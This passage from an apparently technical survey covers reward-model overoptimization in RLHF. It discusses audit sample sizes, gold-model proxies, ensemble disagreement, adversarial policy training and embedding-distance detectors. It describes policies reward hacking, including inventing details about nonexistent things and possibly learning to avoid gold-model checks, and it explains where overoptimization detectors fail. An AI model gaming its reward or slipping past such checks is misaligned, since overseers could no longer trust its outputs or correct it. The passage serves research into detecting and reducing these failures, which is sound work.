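| Fall in accuracy | Comparisons for one test | Per group, with 100 groups | Total for 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 50% | 26 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 75% to 65% | 157 | 365 | 36,500 |
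| 75% to 70% | 610 | 1,430 | 143,000 |
| 75% to 74% | 14,800 | 35,200 | 3.5 million |

The Skywork annotation team, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, would need about a year or more for the third row.

Someone also has to choose the groups. Topic and language are easy to list, and clustering embeddings can suggest others, but it finds only the groups that the embedding separates. If the reward model fails on questions with a false premise and nobody thought to make those questions a group, the failures will be spread over all the groups and lower each one's accuracy only slightly.

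Reusing the test comparisons brings selection inflation back. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A developer who compares many reward models or training checkpoints on the same few hundred labels would probably see a similar bias, and would need a second set of labels to check the winner.

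### Fresh labels on the optimized policy's responses

If annotators compare the new policy's responses with the old policy's, the new policy's win rate shows whether it improved on the old one, whatever the reward model predicts. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 780 comparisons. New labels can also be used to measure how often the reward model agrees with annotators, but this agreement rate is easier to misread.

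Agreement with annotators can fall even when the reward model has not become worse. With Bradley-Terry labels, even a perfect reward model agrees with annotators 75% of the time when the reward difference is 1.1, but only 70% when it is 0.85. A better policy may produce responses that are closer in quality, which alone could cause the five-point drop in the power calculation. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the labels helps identify this, because a perfect model would also predict 70% agreement. With only one label per pair, however, we still cannot separate noise from missing knowledge.

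Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found a more severe version of this problem in verifiers, models that check whether a response meets some condition. One verifier checked whether answers to school mathematics problems had the required format. The developer's audit measured how often the verifier scored a fully successful answer above a failed one. After training, the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%, but the audit score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, which is about chance.

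The verifier still worked. It ranked successful answers above wrongly formatted ones 99.5% of the time. But the policy had learned the format, so 96% of the remaining failures were correctly formatted answers with wrong mathematics, which a format checker cannot recognize. If q is the share of such failures, the audit score is

(1 − q) × (score against format failures) + q × (score against other failures),

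or 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489 = 0.51.

Acting on the low score can do harm. In a test with comments labeled for emotions, the audit ranked a verifier that was worse at its own task (0.57 against 0.68) above a better one, because the worse verifier also detected the other condition for success. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping examples of the old failures in both the audit and any retraining data.

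Those results concern verifiers with one narrow task, but a related problem arises with reward models. If the policy no longer writes rude answers, fresh comparisons contain no evidence about whether the reward model still penalizes them. A developer who retrains only on fresh data might lose that penalty without noticing. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on updated feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

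### A stronger reward model as the judge

Since human labels are slow, researchers often study overoptimization with a "gold" reward model whose scores stand in for true rewards. They use it to label comparisons, train a smaller proxy model on those labels, optimize a policy against the proxy, and score the resulting policy with the gold model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this design in 2022. In their experiments, gold reward rose and then fell as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased.

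That work did not find a clear law for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, a policy trained on M comparisons with a KL budget of D can gain at most

σ√(2·min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is here the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once D exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the limit, so Aouad and colleagues suggest a budget of about log(pM). Nobody knows p in practice, and it matters a great deal. For 40,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 11.3 if every response suits every prompt, but only 1.1 if each suits about one prompt in 40,000. As noted earlier, their model also treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated.

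In a more detailed experiment of this kind, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models built on the same two model families. Both proxies ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

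Gold reward mostly leveled off without falling, so a developer watching for a clear decline would not have seen one. In one Qwen run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. With independent normal errors, the share would have stayed constant.

The two proxies were equally accurate but produced opposite failures. Wang and colleagues asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist.

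| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain without gold gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave high scores to specific claims stated confidently, and the Llama proxy gave them to explanations of how to look something up. Neither held-out accuracy nor average gold reward distinguishes these two failures. Wang and colleagues found them by testing the policies on separate sets of questions. The training prompts rarely contained a false premise, so a random sample of them would have provided little evidence.

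Training can also use gold scores directly. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score on a random share of responses and added a penalty where the proxy's score was much too high. When they checked 20% of responses, separate judge models preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 71.4% of the time. When they checked 2% with ten times the penalty, the rate was 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% without checks.

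A gold model also makes errors. The two Skywork models agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs, but judges from an unrelated family agreed with the Skywork average on only about 86%. Both Skywork models come from the same preference-data project, so some of their agreement may reflect shared mistakes. Afrin and Shihab point out that random noise in the gold model also looks like an error shared by all the reward models compared with it. If the gold model scores a response too low by chance, every one of those reward models appears to have overrated that response.

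A second gold model can remove this effect if its errors are independent of the first's. In Afrin and Shihab's data, the rankings of two candidate gold models correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When the correlation is negative, whether a policy appears to have improved may depend on the choice of gold model.

### Disagreement between reward models

Measuring disagreement among reward models requires no labels. A developer can use it to flag the new responses on which the models differ most, as well as penalize it during training, as described in the section on pessimism. Flagging works only if the models make different mistakes.

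Afrin and Shihab give a simple formula. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance s² and average correlation ρ. Then

- the variance of the average score's error is s²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J), and
- the expected disagreement is s²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For four models with ρ = 0, the error variance of their average is 0.25s² and their disagreement is 0.75s². With ρ = 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.925s² while the disagreement falls to 0.075s², so a detector based on disagreement gives a weaker signal even though the average is less reliable.

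In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging four such models reduces the inflation caused by picking the best of 500 responses from 3.0s to 2.5s. Four independent models would reduce it to 1.5s.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can share an error because they all fit the same wrong labels. In the earlier example with a single comparison of code and plain text, an annotator's unlucky choice would push every model toward code. The data may also lack any comparison that tests a feature, and models built on the same language model then tend to start with the same prediction and keep it. If annotators are consistently misled by confident mistakes, more data will make the models agree more on the same error.

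An error shared by every reward model can't be detected from their scores alone. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to overrate apologies. If every reward model rated apologetic responses one point too high, the scores would be exactly the same as if those responses really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality.

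Combining reward models trained from different starting points helps somewhat. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles were more robust than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but policies could still exploit errors that all the members shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of 1/√n, and notes that models tuned from the same base may have correlated errors. Using different model families does not guarantee an improvement either. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores, judges preferred it to the starting policy only 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a single proxy.

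They also used disagreement between the two proxies to decide which responses the gold model should check. Per check, this improved the policy about as much as choosing responses at random. The share of responses checked rose during training from the planned 5% to 8.2% because the proxies increasingly disagreed. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which might mean that the policy was learning to avoid checks, but the difference from random checking was not statistically significant.

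### Training policies to find disagreement

Formenti and colleagues tested whether deliberate optimization can expose a preference model's errors. They trained five preference models on separate sets of UltraFeedback prompts and treated a language model's preferences as the true ones. On new prompts, the ensemble picked the wrong response in 24.3% of all pairs and in 40.6% of the tenth of pairs on which the five models disagreed most. Disagreement therefore helps locate errors, but checking that tenth would find only about a sixth of them.

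They then set up a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A "leader" policy writes a response to a prompt, and a "follower" policy reads it and writes an alternative on which the five models disagree as much as possible. The leader learns to write responses that keep disagreement low. KL penalties keep both policies close to their starting points.

The table compares the trained and starting policies on new prompts. A pair is "flagged" if its disagreement is higher than that of 90% of the starting policies' pairs.

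| | Starting policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs both flagged and wrongly ranked | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All pairs wrongly ranked | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the yield of flagged errors, so optimization can expose weaknesses that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. But the overall error rate fell, and for the starting policies, disagreement flagged only 4.4 of every 34.3 wrongly ranked pairs, or about 13%.

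Formenti and colleagues count errors per generated pair, but a developer mostly pays for labels, and the trained policies' flagged pairs yield fewer errors per label. Of those pairs, 29.7% were wrongly ranked, compared with 34.3% of all the starting policies' pairs and roughly 44% of the starting policies' flagged pairs. Some of these errors may be close calls of little importance. When only errors with a clear true preference are counted, flagged errors still make up more of the trained policies' pairs (7.0%) than of the starting policies' pairs (2.6%). Formenti and colleagues did not test whether labeling such pairs and retraining makes the preference models harder to exploit.

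### Distance from familiar responses

Another label-free method measures how unusual a response's embedding is. If h is the embedding, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of a set of familiar embeddings, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ).

Like the coverage measure for linear rewards, it gives most weight to directions in which familiar responses rarely vary.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences. In the compressed embedding, they measure how far each response is from responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning, a comparison set that requires no preference labels. They flag a response if a distance at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time under a normal distribution, and use the share of flagged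 responses to decide when to stop training. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers. The tests therefore show agreement with another model's judgment.

Distance also doesn't measure quality, since some unusual responses are very good and some familiar ones are bad. If the reward model slightly overrates length, a policy can gain reward by making every response somewhat longer without leaving the normal range. An embedding that doesn't record whether a legal citation exists will also place an invented citation right next to a real one.

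The detector is weaker still when the embedding has many dimensions. If every response moves by two standard deviations in the same direction, the 1% rule flags 28% of responses with a one-dimensional embedding but only about 2% with 128 dimensions, because ordinary variation in the other 127 directions hides the change. Comparing the average embedding before and after training would easily reveal this shift, but would not show whether it was harmful.

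Other signals come from the training run itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that the policy's hidden states differ between normal and overoptimized responses, though its illustration has only eight of each. Stopping a run when its training loss levels off works poorly. In *EvalStop* (2026), this rule stopped 38.3% of the runs that exploited the reward model and 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. If half of all runs exploited the reward model, about four in ten stopped runs would be healthy.

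### How well accuracy predicts the policy's quality

Because developers have no reliable way to detect overoptimization during training, they rely heavily on a reward model's accuracy measured beforehand. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested how well this accuracy predicts policy quality. It trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and optimized policies against the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's true improvement was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the paper ran without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

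These correlations probably make accuracy look more useful than it is, because the ten models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong. Models that differ in more ways are harder to compare. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations between three benchmarks' rankings of reward models and the performance of the resulting policies. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-N and from 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO.

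Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a different model from the policy, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-N sampling but lagged in PPO. Even among four well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 60.0 to 68.7, the policies' average results differed by at most about two points.

This is partly because best-of-N and PPO use the scores differently. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N, and shows that accuracy plays a different role in policy-gradient methods such as PPO. A reward model could rank every pair correctly with scores that differ by only 0.001, which would give PPO very little to learn from. PPO also moves the policy toward responses that the test set may not contain. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*,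 reward models that reason before they score beat simpler versions on validation data, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained on them.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that, with a fixed number of responses to judge, it is generally better to build test sets with more responses per prompt than with more prompts, under both best-of-N and PPO. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two pairs. With a fixed number of noisy comparisons, extra responses per prompt still helped under best-of-N but gave no clear advantage under PPO. Calibration error predicted almost nothing under either method, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

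More preference data reduces overoptimization. Wang and colleagues trained proxies on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. The share of the proxy's gain that did not appear in the gold model's scores fell from 42% to 25% to 17%.
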